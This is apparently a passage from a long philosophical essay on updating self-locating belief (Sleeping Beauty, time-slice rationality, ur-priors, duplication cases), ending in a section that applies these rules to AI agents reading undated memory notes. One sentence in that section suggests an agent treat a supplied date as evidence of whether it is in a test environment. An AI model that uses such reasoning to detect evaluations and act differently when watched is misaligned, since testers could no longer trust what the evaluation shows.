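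The argument also depends on when the researchers erase her memory. In Schwarz's version, they erase it only if the coin lands tails. If the coin had landed heads and it were Tuesday, the dreaming Beauty would remember being awake on Monday. She doesn't, so she can rule out that case before she wakes, which makes the second premise false. Ackermans accepts that the argument doesn't apply to this version.

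A thirder could try to make the same point with the missing memory. Cian Dorr imagines that the researchers wake Beauty on both days however the coin lands, but use a weaker drug after heads. If the coin landed heads and it is Tuesday, her memory of Monday returns after a minute. During the first minute, she gives each of the four combinations of day and coin result a probability of 1/4. If no memory returns, she rules out heads and Tuesday, and her probability for heads falls to 1/3. Bradley objects that this Beauty might have discovered that it was Tuesday and the coin had landed heads, which the original Beauty never could. Schwarz adds that her Sunday state now has two successors whichever way the coin lands, so his rule also gives 1/3 in Dorr's case and still gives 1/2 in the original.

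### Whether Wednesday should matter

Ackermans uses the timing of the memory loss to argue against Schwarz. If the researchers erase Beauty's memory on Monday night even after heads, her last memories when she wakes on Wednesday, at the end of the experiment, are from Sunday. Wednesday is therefore another successor of her Sunday state, and it takes half of the weight that heads-and-Monday had.

| When the researchers erase her memory | Weight of heads, Monday | Weight of each tails waking | Credence in heads |
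| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| On Monday night, only after tails (Schwarz) | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/2 |
| On Monday night, always (Lewis) | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/3 |
| After every waking (Elga) | 1/4 | 1/6 | 3/7 |

These differences affect only what Beauty remembers on Wednesday, when she will know what day it is, so it is hard to see why they should affect her credence on Monday. In a more extreme case, tails leads to a million wakings, and the researchers immediately tell her the day at all but the first two. Schwarz's rule then makes her about 99.9998% confident of heads at the first waking, because nearly all of the weight that tails had goes to the wakings at which she knows the day.

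This is a serious problem for the rule as Schwarz states it. He admits he doesn't have a fully general rule for such cases. Ackermans proposes to repair the rule by averaging only over wakings that Beauty can't tell apart. Wednesday then takes no weight from Monday, and her credence in heads is 1/2 in all three versions and in the case with a million wakings.

The repaired rule also lets a halfer explain why dreams matter. If Beauty dreams, her next update after Sunday happens in the dream, where she can't tell Monday from Tuesday whichever way the coin landed. She gives each of the four combinations of day and coin result a credence of 1/4, and on waking her credence in heads becomes 1/3. The paper gives 1/2 at one point, but its figures for the dream lead to 1/3. If she doesn't dream, her credence stays at 1/2. Ackermans asks why a dreamless Beauty shouldn't work out what she would have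 believed if she had dreamed, and believe that. A halfer can answer that she should choose whatever maximizes expected accuracy, and that adding a dream changes the calculation.

Ackermans then argues that someone who cares only about accuracy should also count what Beauty believes after she learns that it is Monday. On Sunday she knows that her credence on waking will determine that later credence. If both count equally, and the Brier score measures accuracy, the best credence in heads on waking is about 0.42. The figure depends on both assumptions. A halfer could refuse to count the later credence, arguing that each update should be judged only by the beliefs it directly produces. This reply would be awkward for Schwarz, because he is inclined to judge an update by the whole future course of a person's beliefs, though he hasn't worked out how.

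## Whether past beliefs bind or are only evidence

Schwarz keeps Beauty's credence in heads at 1/2 because he thinks her beliefs on Sunday have some authority over what she should believe on Monday. Many philosophers deny that past beliefs have this authority. This disagreement also affects how to understand Moss's procedure, which starts from Ana's earlier credences but leaves open why they should matter to her now.

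One answer is that rationality governs how beliefs develop from an earlier belief state. This requires a diachronic norm, a rule that relates beliefs at one time directly to beliefs at another. The usual form of conditionalization is an example. The other answer is evidentialism, the view that Ana's credences should match the evidence she has now. Her memory of what she used to think is then one more piece of evidence, like a note in her diary.

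This rarely makes a difference in everyday life, because Ana remembers most of what matters. The two views lead to different conclusions when her present evidence supports a belief less well than her earlier evidence did.

### Treating one's past self like anyone else

Brian Hedden defends the second answer in *Time-slice rationality* (2015). A time-slice is a person as she is at one moment. Builes, in *Time-Slice Rationality and Self-Locating Belief*, takes two claims from Hedden as the definition of the view:

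- Synchronicity: what you ought to believe at one time doesn't depend directly on what you believe at other times.
- Impartiality: your beliefs about your own opinions at other times should play the same role as your beliefs about other people's opinions.

Moss defended a similar view in 2015 under the name "time-slice epistemology". When she compares memory to a remark from someone in a queue, she already treats an earlier self much like another person.

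Hedden's first reason concerns personal identity. *Time-Slice Epistemology for Bayesians* quotes his example of a woman, Pre, who enters a teletransporter in New York. The machine vaporizes her and makes two exact duplicates, Lefty in Los Angeles and Righty in San Francisco. Philosophers disagree about whether either duplicate is Pre. If Lefty learns something, Hedden thinks we can tell what she should believe without settling that question. But conditionalization, as usually stated, requires Lefty to update from Pre's credences only if they are the same person.

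This seems a good objection to rules about persons, but a weaker one to diachronic norms in general. Schwarz asks what updating process you would give intelligent amoebae that regularly split in two, if you wanted them to make the best use of information they had already collected. The question makes sense whether or not an amoeba survives the split. Hedden also objects to replacing identity with psychological continuity, because continuity comes in degrees and he thinks it would be just as arbitrary a basis for a norm. Schwarz admits it is hard to say where to draw the line.

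The second reason is internalism, roughly the view that what you should believe depends only on what is in your mind. Ana's credences from last week are in her mind now only if she remembers them. *Time-Slice Epistemology for Bayesians* reports that Meacham pointed out in 2010 that a norm tying her to those credences makes her rationality depend on something outside her present state.

A third reason comes from David Christensen, who wrote in 2000 about the conflict between coherence over time and impartiality. Suppose Ana knows that yesterday she gave rain a credence of 0.8, while two colleagues with the same evidence gave it 0.5 and 0.2. She thinks all three are equally good at judging the weather. Under conditionalization, she starts from 0.8. Schwarz, citing Christensen, asks why she should start from her own old opinion rather than from one of the others or a mixture.

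An impartial Ana wouldn't always have to give every figure equal weight. She may favour 0.8 because she remembers exactly how she reached it and knows nothing about how her colleagues reached their figures. Her reason would then be what she now knows about the quality of that opinion, not simply that it used to be hers.

### A prior that evidence never changes

If Ana's old credences have no special authority, she needs something else to conditionalize. Meacham, in *Ur-Priors, Conditionalization, and Ur-Prior Conditionalization*, surveys rules that use an ur-prior. Philosophers understand an ur-prior in several ways, including as the credences someone should have with no evidence at all, or as her standards for judging what evidence supports. Call it U. If E is all of her present evidence, then

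Cr(A) = U(A | E), provided that this is defined.

If Ana's evidence only ever grows, this gives the same results as ordinary conditionalization. After learning E₁ she has U(A | E₁). When she also learns E₂, she goes back to the ur-prior and gets U(A | E₁ & E₂), which is what she would have got by conditionalizing her previous credences on E₂. The rules differ when she loses evidence, when her evidence goes out of date, or when she has made a mistake:

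| Ana's situation | Conditionalizing her latest credences | Using the ur-prior |
| --- | --- | --- |
| She saw a fair coin land heads and has forgotten the result | Heads: 1 | Heads: 0.5 |
| An accurate clock showed 9:00 and now shows 9:01 | "It is 9:00": 1 | "It is 9:00": 0 |
| She miscalculated after an earlier report | Rain: 0.75 | Rain: 0.89 |

For the last row, suppose that Ana started at 0.5 and the first forecast should have raised her credence in rain to 0.8, but she slipped and ended up at 0.6. She then gets a second forecast that is twice as likely if rain is coming as if it isn't. If she conditionalizes from 0.6, her odds rise from 3:2 to 3:1, so she carries her mistake forward. If she conditionalizes her ur-prior on all her evidence instead, the slip has no effect. The second forecast then doubles the 4:1 odds she should have had, giving 8:1.

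Meacham thinks a defender of conditionalization can reasonably say that the rule describes ideal reasoners, who never forget or make mistakes. Someone who wants a rule for less ideal people may still prefer an ur-prior. Meacham reports that he and Schwarz have both argued that the intuition in favour of 0.5 in the forgotten coin example rests on internalism or evidentialism. If so, the intuition isn't an independent argument for those views.

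Under a rule of this kind, a person's credences depend heavily on her ur-prior. Hedden makes the strong claim that there is exactly one rational prior, so any body of evidence supports exactly one set of credences. Meacham gives the example of two theories that fit all the data, one simpler and the other better at unifying different phenomena. It seems that reasonable people could disagree about which is more likely. If ur-priors are a person's own standards, she can differ from her colleagues and even change her mind about how much simplicity matters. Ana would then use her own standards because she holds them now, which is consistent with Synchronicity.

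*Time-Slice Epistemology for Bayesians* describes another problem with Hedden's version. Suppose a moving shadow makes it seem to Ana that somebody is behind her. She turns round and sees that it is only a tree. If memory preserves what she learned a moment ago, her total evidence now includes both that somebody is there and that nobody is. Probabilities given a contradiction are undefined, so the rule gives her no credences. Letting memory preserve more brings Hedden's rule closer to conditionalization but produces more of these conflicts.

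An obvious repair is to say that Ana's evidence is only that it seemed to her a moment ago that somebody was there. This is consistent with it now seeming to her that nobody is there. But her memory then supports a conclusion about the world only to the extent that such appearances are reliable according to her ur-prior.

### Moss's procedure without a diachronic norm

Moss accepts time-slice epistemology, but her procedure starts from past credences. The two are compatible if we read the first step as being about what Ana recalls. Cr_old in the formula for the provisional credence then stands for the credences that Ana's present memory attributes to her earlier self, so everything in the formula is part of her present state. The procedure is a way of working out what her present evidence supports when much of that evidence is about her own earlier opinions.

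The two views differ when memory is wrong. Suppose Ana had credence 0.6 that her train was on time, but now misremembers it as 0.8 and has no reason to doubt the memory. If her past credence binds her, she should still have 0.6, and she has moved to 0.8 by accident. If only her present evidence counts, 0.8 may be the right credence.

She might also be unsure what she used to think. *Time-Slice Epistemology for Bayesians* describes a rule of Meacham's for this situation, which he offered to people with internalist leanings without endorsing it himself:

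New(A) = the sum, over all i, of P(my previous credences were pᵢ) × pᵢ(A | E).

For instance, suppose Ana is 70% confident that her previous credence in A, conditional on what she has now learned, was 0.8, and 30% confident that it was 0.4. Her credence in A should now be 0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.68. If she is certain what her credences were, and is right, the rule agrees with conditionalization. To combine the rule with Moss's procedure, Ana would have to bring each candidate credence up to date before conditionalizing, since otherwise she would regain her outdated certainties about the time.

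On the time-slice reading, though, Moss's two steps are incomplete. Ana's memories bear on what she should believe now only because she has reason to trust them, and her trust can't rest entirely on other memories. She needs a view of how reliable her memory is that doesn't itself come from memory, and an ur-prior is the natural place to look for one. This view makes a difference for the traveller to Shangri La, who knows that a device may have altered her memory.

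### Whether the date can bear on anything else

Builes argues that time-slice rationality also settles Sleeping Beauty in favour of the double halfers. Like Schwarz, he has to choose between total accuracy, which favours a credence of 1/3 in heads, and average accuracy, which favours 1/2. He then introduces a variant, Duplicating Beauty, in which Beauty wakes on Monday and leaves. If a fair coin tossed that night lands tails, somebody makes a perfect duplicate of her, who wakes on Tuesday in the same state.

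If Beauty wants to minimize her own total inaccuracy, her best credence is 1/3 in the original case. In the new case it is 1/2, because the Tuesday waking now belongs to someone else and she has only one waking either way. Nothing else relevant has changed, and a time-slicer thinks such facts about identity shouldn't affect what Beauty ought to believe. Builes concludes that she should care only about the accuracy of her present time-slice. Since she doesn't know which one that is, she should average over those it might be.

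The general result is what Builes, following the philosopher Briggs, calls the Halfer Rule. For any de dicto proposition X,

Cr(X) = U(X | E\*),

where E\* is the strongest de dicto proposition that follows from her total evidence. "Today is Monday" tells Beauty nothing about the world that she didn't know already, so it leaves her credence in heads alone. Information that is only about who or when one is therefore never bears on anything else, which is the Relevance-Limiting Thesis that Titelbaum rejects.

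A thirder can respond in at least two ways. She could add up the inaccuracy of every waking that Beauty can't tell from her own, no matter whose it is. Minimizing the expected total gives a credence of 1/3 in both stories and doesn't depend on identity, though Builes would say that a time-slice has no reason to care about the others. She could also object to how he calculates the average. He gives heads a weight of 1/2 because that is its chance. But if Beauty should already have a credence of 1/3 in heads on waking, then 1/3 also minimizes her present time-slice's expected inaccuracy. So the argument seems to assume part of what the two sides disagree about.

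Builes also points to trouble for thirders in cosmology. Suppose an early quantum event gave the universe a 1/2 chance of repeating its history forever and a 1/2 chance of expanding forever. Hannes Leitgeb has argued that thirders must then be certain that history repeats itself. They could avoid this by counting only their own wakings, but time-slicers can't do this because it makes personal identity matter again.

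Rules like the Halfer Rule have a similar problem. Schwarz considers someone with credence 1/2 in the Everett interpretation of quantum mechanics, under which every possible result of a measurement occurs on some branch of the universe. She measures a particle, and the result can be M or T. She thinks the two results are equally likely if the Everett interpretation is false.

1. She starts with 1/2 for Everett, 1/4 for a single M result and 1/4 for a single T result.
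2. She sees M. The de dicto part of this is that M occurs somewhere, which excludes only the last possibility.
3. Her credence in Everett becomes (1/2) / (3/4) = 2/3.

She would also have reached 2/3 if she had seen T. After ten such measurements, she would be about 99.9% confident of Everett, whatever the results. A bookmaker could exploit this. Before the first measurement, she would think it fair to win $3 if Everett is false and lose $3 if it is true. Afterwards, she would think it fair to win $2 if it is true and lose $4 if it is false. Together, the bets lose her $1 either way. If she could also use the self-locating fact that she is on a branch with an M result, she would rule out some of the Everett possibilities as well, and her credence could stay at 1/2.

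Topey (2022), in *Higher-Order Evidence and the Dynamics of Self-Location*, gives another reason to think that the time can matter, using a case where nobody loses track of it. Aisha, a pilot, has to work out whether she has enough fuel to reach a distant airstrip. On Sunday evening she already knows all the data, and knows that at 10 on Monday she will have hypoxia, a lack of oxygen that makes pilots' calculations correct only half the time. On Monday she learns only that it is now 10 o'clock.

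Suppose the data support one answer about the fuel to degree 0.9. If Aisha trusts her calculation on Monday, her credence in that answer will be 0.9 or 0.1, as if at random. Her expected inaccuracy on the Brier score is then 0.5 × 0.1² + 0.5 × 0.9² = 0.41. If she ignores the calculation and adopts a credence of 0.5, her expected inaccuracy is 0.25. So she should become less confident, even though only the time has changed. She can't rely on Sunday's answer instead, because hypoxia also distorts memories of earlier calculations.

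If Topey is right, the Halfer Rule fails for Aisha, and so does the claim behind Moss's first step, that time passing never changes de dicto credences by itself. The exception may be narrow, though, because it requires someone who knows she will be unable to reason properly. Schwarz, who defends a principle close to Moss's claim, allows that people with reason to doubt their own rationality may be exceptions to it. But Topey thinks even an ideal reasoner can't be certain in advance that she is immune to hypoxia or drugs.

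### A duplicate brain

The case for giving past beliefs direct authority rests largely on examples of duplication. In one, which Schwarz calls Vat, you decide on Monday to build a duplicate of your brain and keep it in a vat. You are confident that you are not such a brain. On Friday you switch the duplicate on, and it has the same experiences and apparent memories as you. How confident should you now be that you are the ordinary person?

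Evidentialism seems to give the answer 1/2, on three assumptions:

1. Your evidence makes it highly probable that there are two such brains, one in a body and one in a vat, and that you have one of them.
2. Since the two are the same on the inside, your evidence is either compatible with your being in both positions or with neither.
3. If your evidence leaves open two positions in the same world, it supports them equally.

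Schwarz thinks you should stay confident that you are the ordinary person. You already knew on Monday that a duplicate would exist on Friday, and you didn't think this would make it doubtful who you were, so the duplicate's existence shouldn't change your mind when Friday comes.

He supports this with a bet, changing the case so that you copy your whole body and its surroundings. On Monday you pay $0.90 for a ticket worth $1 if you once went to school. On Saturday you think there is a 50% chance that you are the new duplicate, who never went to school, so you value the ticket at $0.50. A bookmaker offers you $0.60 for it and you sell, at a loss of $0.30. The bookmaker can do this without knowing anything you don't.

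The evidentialist can look at Saturday's bet differently. Selling the ticket for $0.60 is the same as paying $0.40 for a bet that pays $1 if you never went to school, and Schwarz supposes that the bookmaker might offer your duplicate this bet too.

| | You | Your duplicate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Monday's ticket | +$0.10 | |
| Saturday's bet | −$0.40 | +$0.60 |
| Total | −$0.30 | +$0.60 |

If both of you accept, the bookmaker loses $0.30. Someone who doesn't know which of the two she is can expect to gain $0.10 from Saturday's bet. Schwarz admits the bookmaker may not profit, but says this doesn't affect his argument. An ideally rational person who cares only about her own wealth would not knowingly make a series of trades that is bound to reduce it. A time-slicer can reply that each trade was sensible for the person making it at the time, and that she was never obliged to use one set of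 beliefs on both days.

Schwarz also argues from accuracy. If you become unsure who you are, you lose your knowledge of where you were born and went to school, and you could predict this loss. But the result depends on whose accuracy counts. Suppose you, the original, and your duplicate must have the same credence in being the original. If it is 1, your Brier score is 0 and your duplicate's is 1. If it is 1/2, you both score 0.25. Lower scores are better, so a credence of 1 is better for you but worse on average for the two of you.

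In Sleeping Beauty, Schwarz counted both tails wakings equally, because both continue Beauty's Sunday state. He therefore needs to deny that the brain in the vat continues yours, and he admits that this isn't obvious. To make the denial more plausible, he suggests a different way of building the brain. Somebody copies the brain of a man called Pedro many times, changes the copies at random until one happens to match yours, and destroys the rest. The matching brain then didn't get its beliefs from you. If a machine copied you directly, it would be much harder to say why only one of the two people continues your earlier belief state.

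Adam Elga reached the opposite conclusion to Schwarz's in a 2004 paper. As Schwarz describes the case, a character called Dr Evil learns that somebody has made a perfect duplicate of him and his surroundings. Elga argues that Dr Evil should become unsure whether he is the duplicate, because the two have the same evidence and so should have the same doubts. Schwarz thinks he should remain confident that he is Dr Evil, because only the real Dr Evil has an earlier belief state to preserve. The duplicate would be wrong if he reasoned in the same way from what he seems to remember.

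Schwarz uses another case to show that he is not relying on the ordinary assumption that brain-in-a-vat stories are absurd. Aliens make a distant duplicate of Earth, and ten years later they turn everyone on the original Earth, but nobody on the duplicate, into a brain in a vat. You know their plan in advance. According to Schwarz, if you have kept track of the time, you should become confident after ten years that you are a brain in a vat. An evidentialist who assumes that such stories are always improbable would disagree with him even more here than in the first case.

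Evidentialists can also reply that your genuine memories of going to school are evidence that your duplicate lacks, which could protect your confidence in Vat. Schwarz answers with the Three Chests case, where counting only genuine memories as evidence makes your credence rise predictably, whatever you see.

### Fission Gamble

Schwarz's last case doesn't depend on memory loss or on whether a duplicate continues your beliefs. You and Pedro fall asleep, and someone tosses a coin with a 0.99 chance of heads. If it lands heads, you wake in one of 100 identical-looking rooms, and a machine splits Pedro into 99 copies who wake in the others. If it lands tails, the machine splits you into 99 copies instead and Pedro isn't copied. You know this setup in advance. When you wake, you can tell that you aren't Pedro or one of his copies. How confident should you be that the coin landed heads?

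Suppose you first ignore who you are and consider only that you have woken in one of the rooms. Your credence in heads is 0.99, and you might equally well be in any room. You then take into account that you aren't a Pedro:

| | Credence from the known chance | Share of rooms without a Pedro | Product |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Heads | 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.0099 |
| Tails | 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.0099 |

The products are equal, so your credence in heads becomes 0.0099 / (0.0099 + 0.0099) = 0.5. Schwarz says it should have stayed at 0.99, because you have learned nothing that, before the toss, you would have regarded as a reason to doubt heads. You also haven't forgotten anything.

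There is a case for the lower figure. In 100 typical runs, the 99 that land heads would each produce one person with your memories, and the one that lands tails would produce 99, so half of these people would wake after heads. As in Sleeping Beauty, the answer depends on whether to count people or runs. Schwarz prefers average to total accuracy, which favours counting runs. He doesn't claim that a bookmaker could clearly exploit you, since it is uncertain how to count the winnings and losses of 99 people.

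Time-slicers do not all have to accept 0.5 either. The Halfer Rule gives 0.99, because it considers only the de dicto part of your evidence, and somebody with your memories wakes in one of the rooms whichever way the coin lands. Someone who follows Builes can therefore agree with Schwarz about this coin without giving past beliefs any authority, but she then has to explain why seeing M or T should make her more confident of the Everett interpretation.

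For the purpose of updating, Schwarz counts everyone who comes out of the machine with your beliefs as you. Someone who thinks people don't survive being split into 99 might object that you should become certain of heads, because you would have found out that you still exist, and you could find that out only if the coin landed heads. Schwarz replies that anyone who reasoned this way would have to be certain that the Everett interpretation is false, however good the physical evidence for it was, because it implies that people constantly split.

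### Rules for a process

Evidentialists can grant that Vat leads to lower accuracy and bad bets, and say that this is what happens to people who lose information. Someone whose notes burn in a fire is also worse off through no fault of her own. Schwarz answers that nothing in Vat forces you to become unsure who you are. You still have your earlier belief and can keep it, unlike in a case where someone has erased it. But an evidentialist may reply that you have still lost evidence, since on Monday your evidence distinguished you from everyone else and by Friday it doesn't, and that keeping the belief ignores this loss.

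Defenders of diachronic norms have a more general reply to the question of why Ana should start from her own old credences. Schwarz says that anyone who asks this wrongly assumes Ana has to choose among several old opinions. As in his reply to the comparison with an expert, he says an updating rule describes how one belief state develops into the next. Her colleagues' opinions may enter that process as evidence, but it starts from her own old credences.

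Podgorski (2016) had made a similar point in *A Reply to the Synchronist*, arguing that norms on processes escape Hedden's objections. He accepts that Impartiality is well motivated. In *Mental Processes and Synchronicity*, Hedden finds Podgorski's cases unconvincing but allows that there may be rational requirements on processes such as reasoning. He thinks such requirements are compatible with his view as long as they derive from more basic requirements that apply at single times.

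Schwarz doubts that they could. He imagines a creature made of one-second segments of many rational people, in random order. Each segment is coherent, but the creature changes the subject after every word and never finishes a meal. Schwarz thinks we wouldn't recognize it as an agent, let alone a rational one. A time-slicer could agree that it isn't much of an agent and still say that each segment believes what its own evidence supports. The example is stronger evidence that we care about minds being coherent over time than that a rule of belief must explain why.

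Jennifer Carr, whom Schwarz cites for related concerns, also defends diachronic norms. She thinks that if we were programming a robot to gather information as well as possible, we would make it update by conditionalization, not merely plan to. We would be choosing the rule from outside, so it wouldn't matter whether the robot could later check that it had followed it. Carr doesn't think conditionalization is right as it stands, partly because of self-locating beliefs, and she looks for a replacement that falls between keeping old beliefs and following present evidence alone.

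Her robot example also helps show what Hedden would have to derive. A robot with a reliable memory should normally carry its conclusions forward, and Hedden can explain this by saying that its stored conclusions are good evidence now. This doesn't explain why you should stay confident in Vat, because your duplicate has the same stored conclusions, which in its case are false.

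## How the two steps apply to AI systems with stored memory

Carr's robot is imaginary, but many AI systems now write down a conclusion in one session and read it in another. Most of these systems are language-model agents. A language model is a program that produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. An agent is a language model with tools for tasks such as opening files or running other programs. An agent that reads "the release is tomorrow" in a note from an earlier session has much the same problem as Ana when she remembers thinking "it is the fourth".

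No published work seems to apply rules for updating centred worlds to language-model agents. *What "I" Means, Technically*, a blog post by anotherpanacea, comes close by applying Perry's and Lewis's ideas to chatbots, but it doesn't discuss how a chatbot's beliefs should change over time. The comparison with Moss's procedure below is therefore an inference from how agents work. This section refers to what an agent believes for convenience, although it is disputed whether agents believe anything.

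### Four stores of information

An agent can draw on four stores of information, which differ in who wrote them and in what they keep:

| Store | Who wrote it | Date | Degrees of confidence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Trained weights | A training process, using other people's text | One cutoff date for everything | Only as probabilities of wordings |
| Current context | Developer, user, tools and the model itself | Only if someone supplies it | Only if someone puts them into words |
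| Notes saved between sessions | The model or the user | Only if the writer or the application adds it | Only if the writer adds them |
| Summaries of a long session | Usually the model | Only if the writer adds it | Only if the writer adds them |

The model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, reflect text from before a cutoff date. Anthropic's page *Claude Fable 5.1* gives that model a cutoff of June 2026 and a release date of 1 September 2026. Cutoffs vary a lot between models. Anthropic's *How up-to-date is Claude's training data?* gives August 2023 for Claude Opus 3 and January 2026 for Claude Fable 5. The cutoff applies to the whole model, so the weights don't come with a separate date for each fact.

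Weights do keep something like degrees of confidence, because the model gives a probability to each possible next token. But *Semantic Bayesian World Models* (2026) argues that these credences attach to phrasings rather than propositions, so nobody can isolate one belief and update it. For example, a model might give a sentence a probability of 0.9 in English and 0.6 in French. This would also undermine proxies, since Ana's credence in "it is 3:00" carries over to the proposition about the cup only if her credences attach to propositions. The paper accepts that a language model could refute this argument if its credences stayed coherent across paraphrases, translations and all entailments.

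The current context is all the text the model can read at that moment. It includes the developer's instructions (the system prompt), the user's messages, any tool outputs and the model's own earlier replies. According to Anthropic's *System prompts*, Claude's web and mobile apps use a system prompt to supply the current date at the start of every conversation. These prompts don't apply to Anthropic's API, which developers use to connect their own programs to Claude, so developers who want the model to have the date should supply it themselves. Even in an app, the date at the top of a conversation will be wrong if the user comes back a week later and it hasn't been updated.

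Anthropic's *Memory tool* describes notes that last from one session to the next. Claude sends a request to create or edit a file, and the developer's application carries it out and stores the result. When Claude opens its memory directory, the recommended listing shows each file's size and path but not when it was written. Developers can return different text, so they could add dates. There is no field for confidence, so the note itself has to express it with a word such as "probably" or a number. Docker's *Memory Tool* stores entries in a database that the agent can search by keyword.

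An unofficial guide on the site claudekit advises writing an absolute date such as 2026-05-15 in a note instead of "tomorrow". In Moss's terms, this means finding a proxy before storing the belief. It helps only if the agent can find out the current date both when it writes the note and when it reads it later.

Summaries deal with a different problem, the limit on how much text a model can read at once. Anthropic's *Compaction* describes a process in which Claude writes a summary when a conversation passes a set length, by default 150,000 tokens, and the API drops the earlier messages. Under the standard instructions, Claude is to include "the state, next steps, learnings etc.", with no mention of dates or degrees of confidence. Developers can replace these instructions with their own.

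According to the newer *Compaction overview* from Anthropic, developers can also keep the most recent messages word for word, or have Claude write the summary in the background while work continues. A background summary may be out of date by the time the developer inserts it. For example, it may include "the tests are still running" when the tests have already finished.

### What plays each part

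In Moss's procedure, an AI agent's notes and summaries replace recall. They record what an earlier session concluded and, at best, how confident it was. A new user message or search result is newly learned evidence. The model's weights are harder to classify, since no earlier session wrote them.

The weights look most like an ur-prior, since in ordinary use they don't change between sessions. Yesterday's session can therefore affect today's only through saved text. This fits the time-slice reading of Moss's procedure, on which past credences matter only as present evidence, better than the idea of one belief state that continually develops into the next. But if the developer switches to a newer model, the system updates a different prior, with a later cutoff date, on the same notes.

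AI systems have no obvious equivalent of a person's sense of elapsed time. In *Discrete Minds in a Continuous World*, Wang, Bai and colleagues (2025) distinguish an active state, in which the model reads input and produces a reply, from a standby state, in which it waits and computes nothing. The model is in the same condition after a month on standby as after an hour. The length of the next message is a poor guide to how long the model waited, because a user can spend an hour writing one line or paste in a long document in a second.

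A model can estimate elapsed time better while it is producing text. Given a rate of 50 tokens a second, it can calculate that a 3,000-token reply took about a minute. This resembles Titelbaum's example of someone who tells the time by watching a film she knows by heart. But token counts don't measure the gap between sessions, which is the interval that matters for a stored note.

An agent must therefore get the interval from a timestamp or guess it. *Your LLM Agents are Temporally Blind* (2025) uses "temporal blindness" to mean agents' tendency to ignore how much real time has passed between messages. In *ChronoState*, Siavoshian, Ramadan and colleagues (2026) fed the number of elapsed seconds into a model's internal calculations instead of its text. They stress that the model does not measure time itself, so an outside clock still has to supply the number. They also found that a timestamp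 in the text worked better after suitable training. But they see some use for a separate channel, because a developer may leave a timestamp out, a user's message may contradict it, or it may get lost in a long context.

### A note about tomorrow

Suppose an agent is preparing for the release of a program. It has credence 0.9 that the release is one day away and 0.1 that it is three days away, and it writes "the release is tomorrow" in a note, along with these credences. In a later session, the agent reads the undated note. Based on how often people usually open sessions, it assigns credence 0.5 to one day having passed, 0.3 to two days and 0.2 to four. It has no reason to think the gap depends on the release date.

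The first step multiplies the credences:

| | One day since the note | Two days | Four days |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Release one day after the note | Today: 0.45 | Yesterday: 0.27 | Three days ago: 0.18 |
| Release three days after the note | In two days: 0.05 | Tomorrow: 0.03 | Yesterday: 0.02 |

The user then mentions that the release day hasn't passed. This rules out every possibility in which the release was yesterday or earlier, and leaves 0.45 + 0.05 + 0.03 = 0.53. Dividing by 0.53 gives the final credences:

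| Release day | Both steps | Copying the note unchanged |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Today | 0.85 | 0 |
| Tomorrow | 0.06 | 0.9 |
| In two days | 0.09 | 0 |
| In three days | 0 | 0.1 |

If the agent copies the note unchanged, the user's remark doesn't help, because none of the copied possibilities is in the past. The agent will probably put off until tomorrow what it needs to do today. If it uses both steps, the remark also raises its credence that only one day has passed from 0.5 to 0.50 / 0.53, or about 0.94.

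The credences of 0.9 and 0.1 in the note matter. Suppose the note had contained only the word "tomorrow", the reading session had treated this as certain, and the developer's application had supplied a reliable date showing that two days had passed. The session would then be certain that the release was yesterday. If the user said that the release day hadn't passed, updating on that statement would require dividing by zero. With the original credences, the session would conclude that the release must be tomorrow. An agent that had copied the note unchanged would also be fairly confident that the release was tomorrow, but only by luck.

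The gap might also depend on the release date. If someone always opens the next session on the morning of the release, the agent should be certain that the release is today. It should also have credence 0.9 that one day has passed since the note and 0.1 that three days have. Moss's formula can represent this because P_now can differ from world to world.

### Where the interval comes from

An agent has no feeling of elapsed time on which to base P_now. If its note is dated and the system prompt gives today's date, P_now should assign credence 1 to the elapsed time being the difference between the two dates.

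An agent that fully trusts today's date can use it in the first step, since the date affects only its estimate of how much time has passed. But developers sometimes run agents in test environments with made-up dates. An agent that isn't sure whether it is in one should treat the date as evidence in the second step, because the date also bears on whether it is in a test. Ana should do the same when she looks at a clock that may be wrong.

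Dates on files can also mislead. The memory tool lets Claude replace a single line of a file, so an edit today can give today's date to a file whose other lines are a month old. Dating each entry would avoid this.

If a memory has no dates at all, the agent must guess from general knowledge. For trained weights, it can fairly safely conclude that time has passed since their cutoff. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.1 two months after the end of its cutoff month and doesn't plan to retire it before September 2027. If the model assumed that the present was its cutoff date, it would be wrong in every conversation with the public. Simon Willison, a software blogger, gives the example of Claude 4.6, whose system prompt had to say that Donald Trump was president because the model would otherwise deny it. Anthropic removed this sentence for Claude 4.7, which has a later cutoff.

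The successor rule of Meacham and Schwarz would get the interval from the session that wrote the note. That session needs credences about when someone will open the next session, which is its successor. If it gave 0.5 to one day, 0.3 to two days and 0.2 to four days, independently of the release date, the rule gives the same answer as Moss's procedure. If it recorded no such credences, the rule lacks the starting credences it needs.

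This will often happen, because an agent usually can't tell when its user will come back. But if an agent is scheduled to run every night, the writer can record when it expects the next session to begin, just as the coma patient could write herself a note about how long she would probably be asleep. An agent has no feeling of elapsed time that could conflict with the writer's estimate, so the error in the coma case can't arise in the same way, though a careless default guess could still cause it.

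The successor rule also works only if every session passes on what it has learned. If Tuesday's session learns that the release has moved and writes nothing, Wednesday's session will start from Monday's outdated note. Anthropic recommends that every session on a long software project read a progress log when it starts and update it before it ends. The memory tool's standard instructions also tell Claude to assume it could be interrupted at any moment, so it shouldn't leave all its notes until the end.

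Schwarz's point that a person's previous credences are hers by definition doesn't hold for an agent with a directory of notes. The agent has to work out which session a note came from, and when it was written, before it can use it. Moss's comparison with testimony therefore suits agents better than people.

### Sharing a memory store

Working out who wrote a note is harder if several sessions write to the same store. In Claude Code, Anthropic's agent for programmers, Claude writes notes for itself in a feature called auto memory. According to Anthropic's *How Claude remembers your project*, all worktrees (separate working copies of the same code) of a project on one machine share one directory of these notes. Sessions in two worktrees could be running at the same time.

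Suppose one session writes "I am rewriting the payment code" and a second session reads it. If the second session adopts the content unchanged, it will believe that it is the one rewriting the payment code, just as Weber's hearer came to believe that she had Groat's disease. Moss's solution is to store a de dicto proposition, such as "session 14 is rewriting the payment code on 6 October". The reading session then needs to know whether it is session 14 and what day it is.

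Some notes might belong to the whole group. *Collective De Se Thoughts and Centered Worlds* (Liao, 2014) examines self-locating thoughts that we attribute to groups such as bands and teams. If a session writes "we have finished the payment code", every other session in the group can accept this without working out who wrote it. They may still need to know when it was written, because a note like "we are about to start the tests" goes out of date for a group just as it does for one session.

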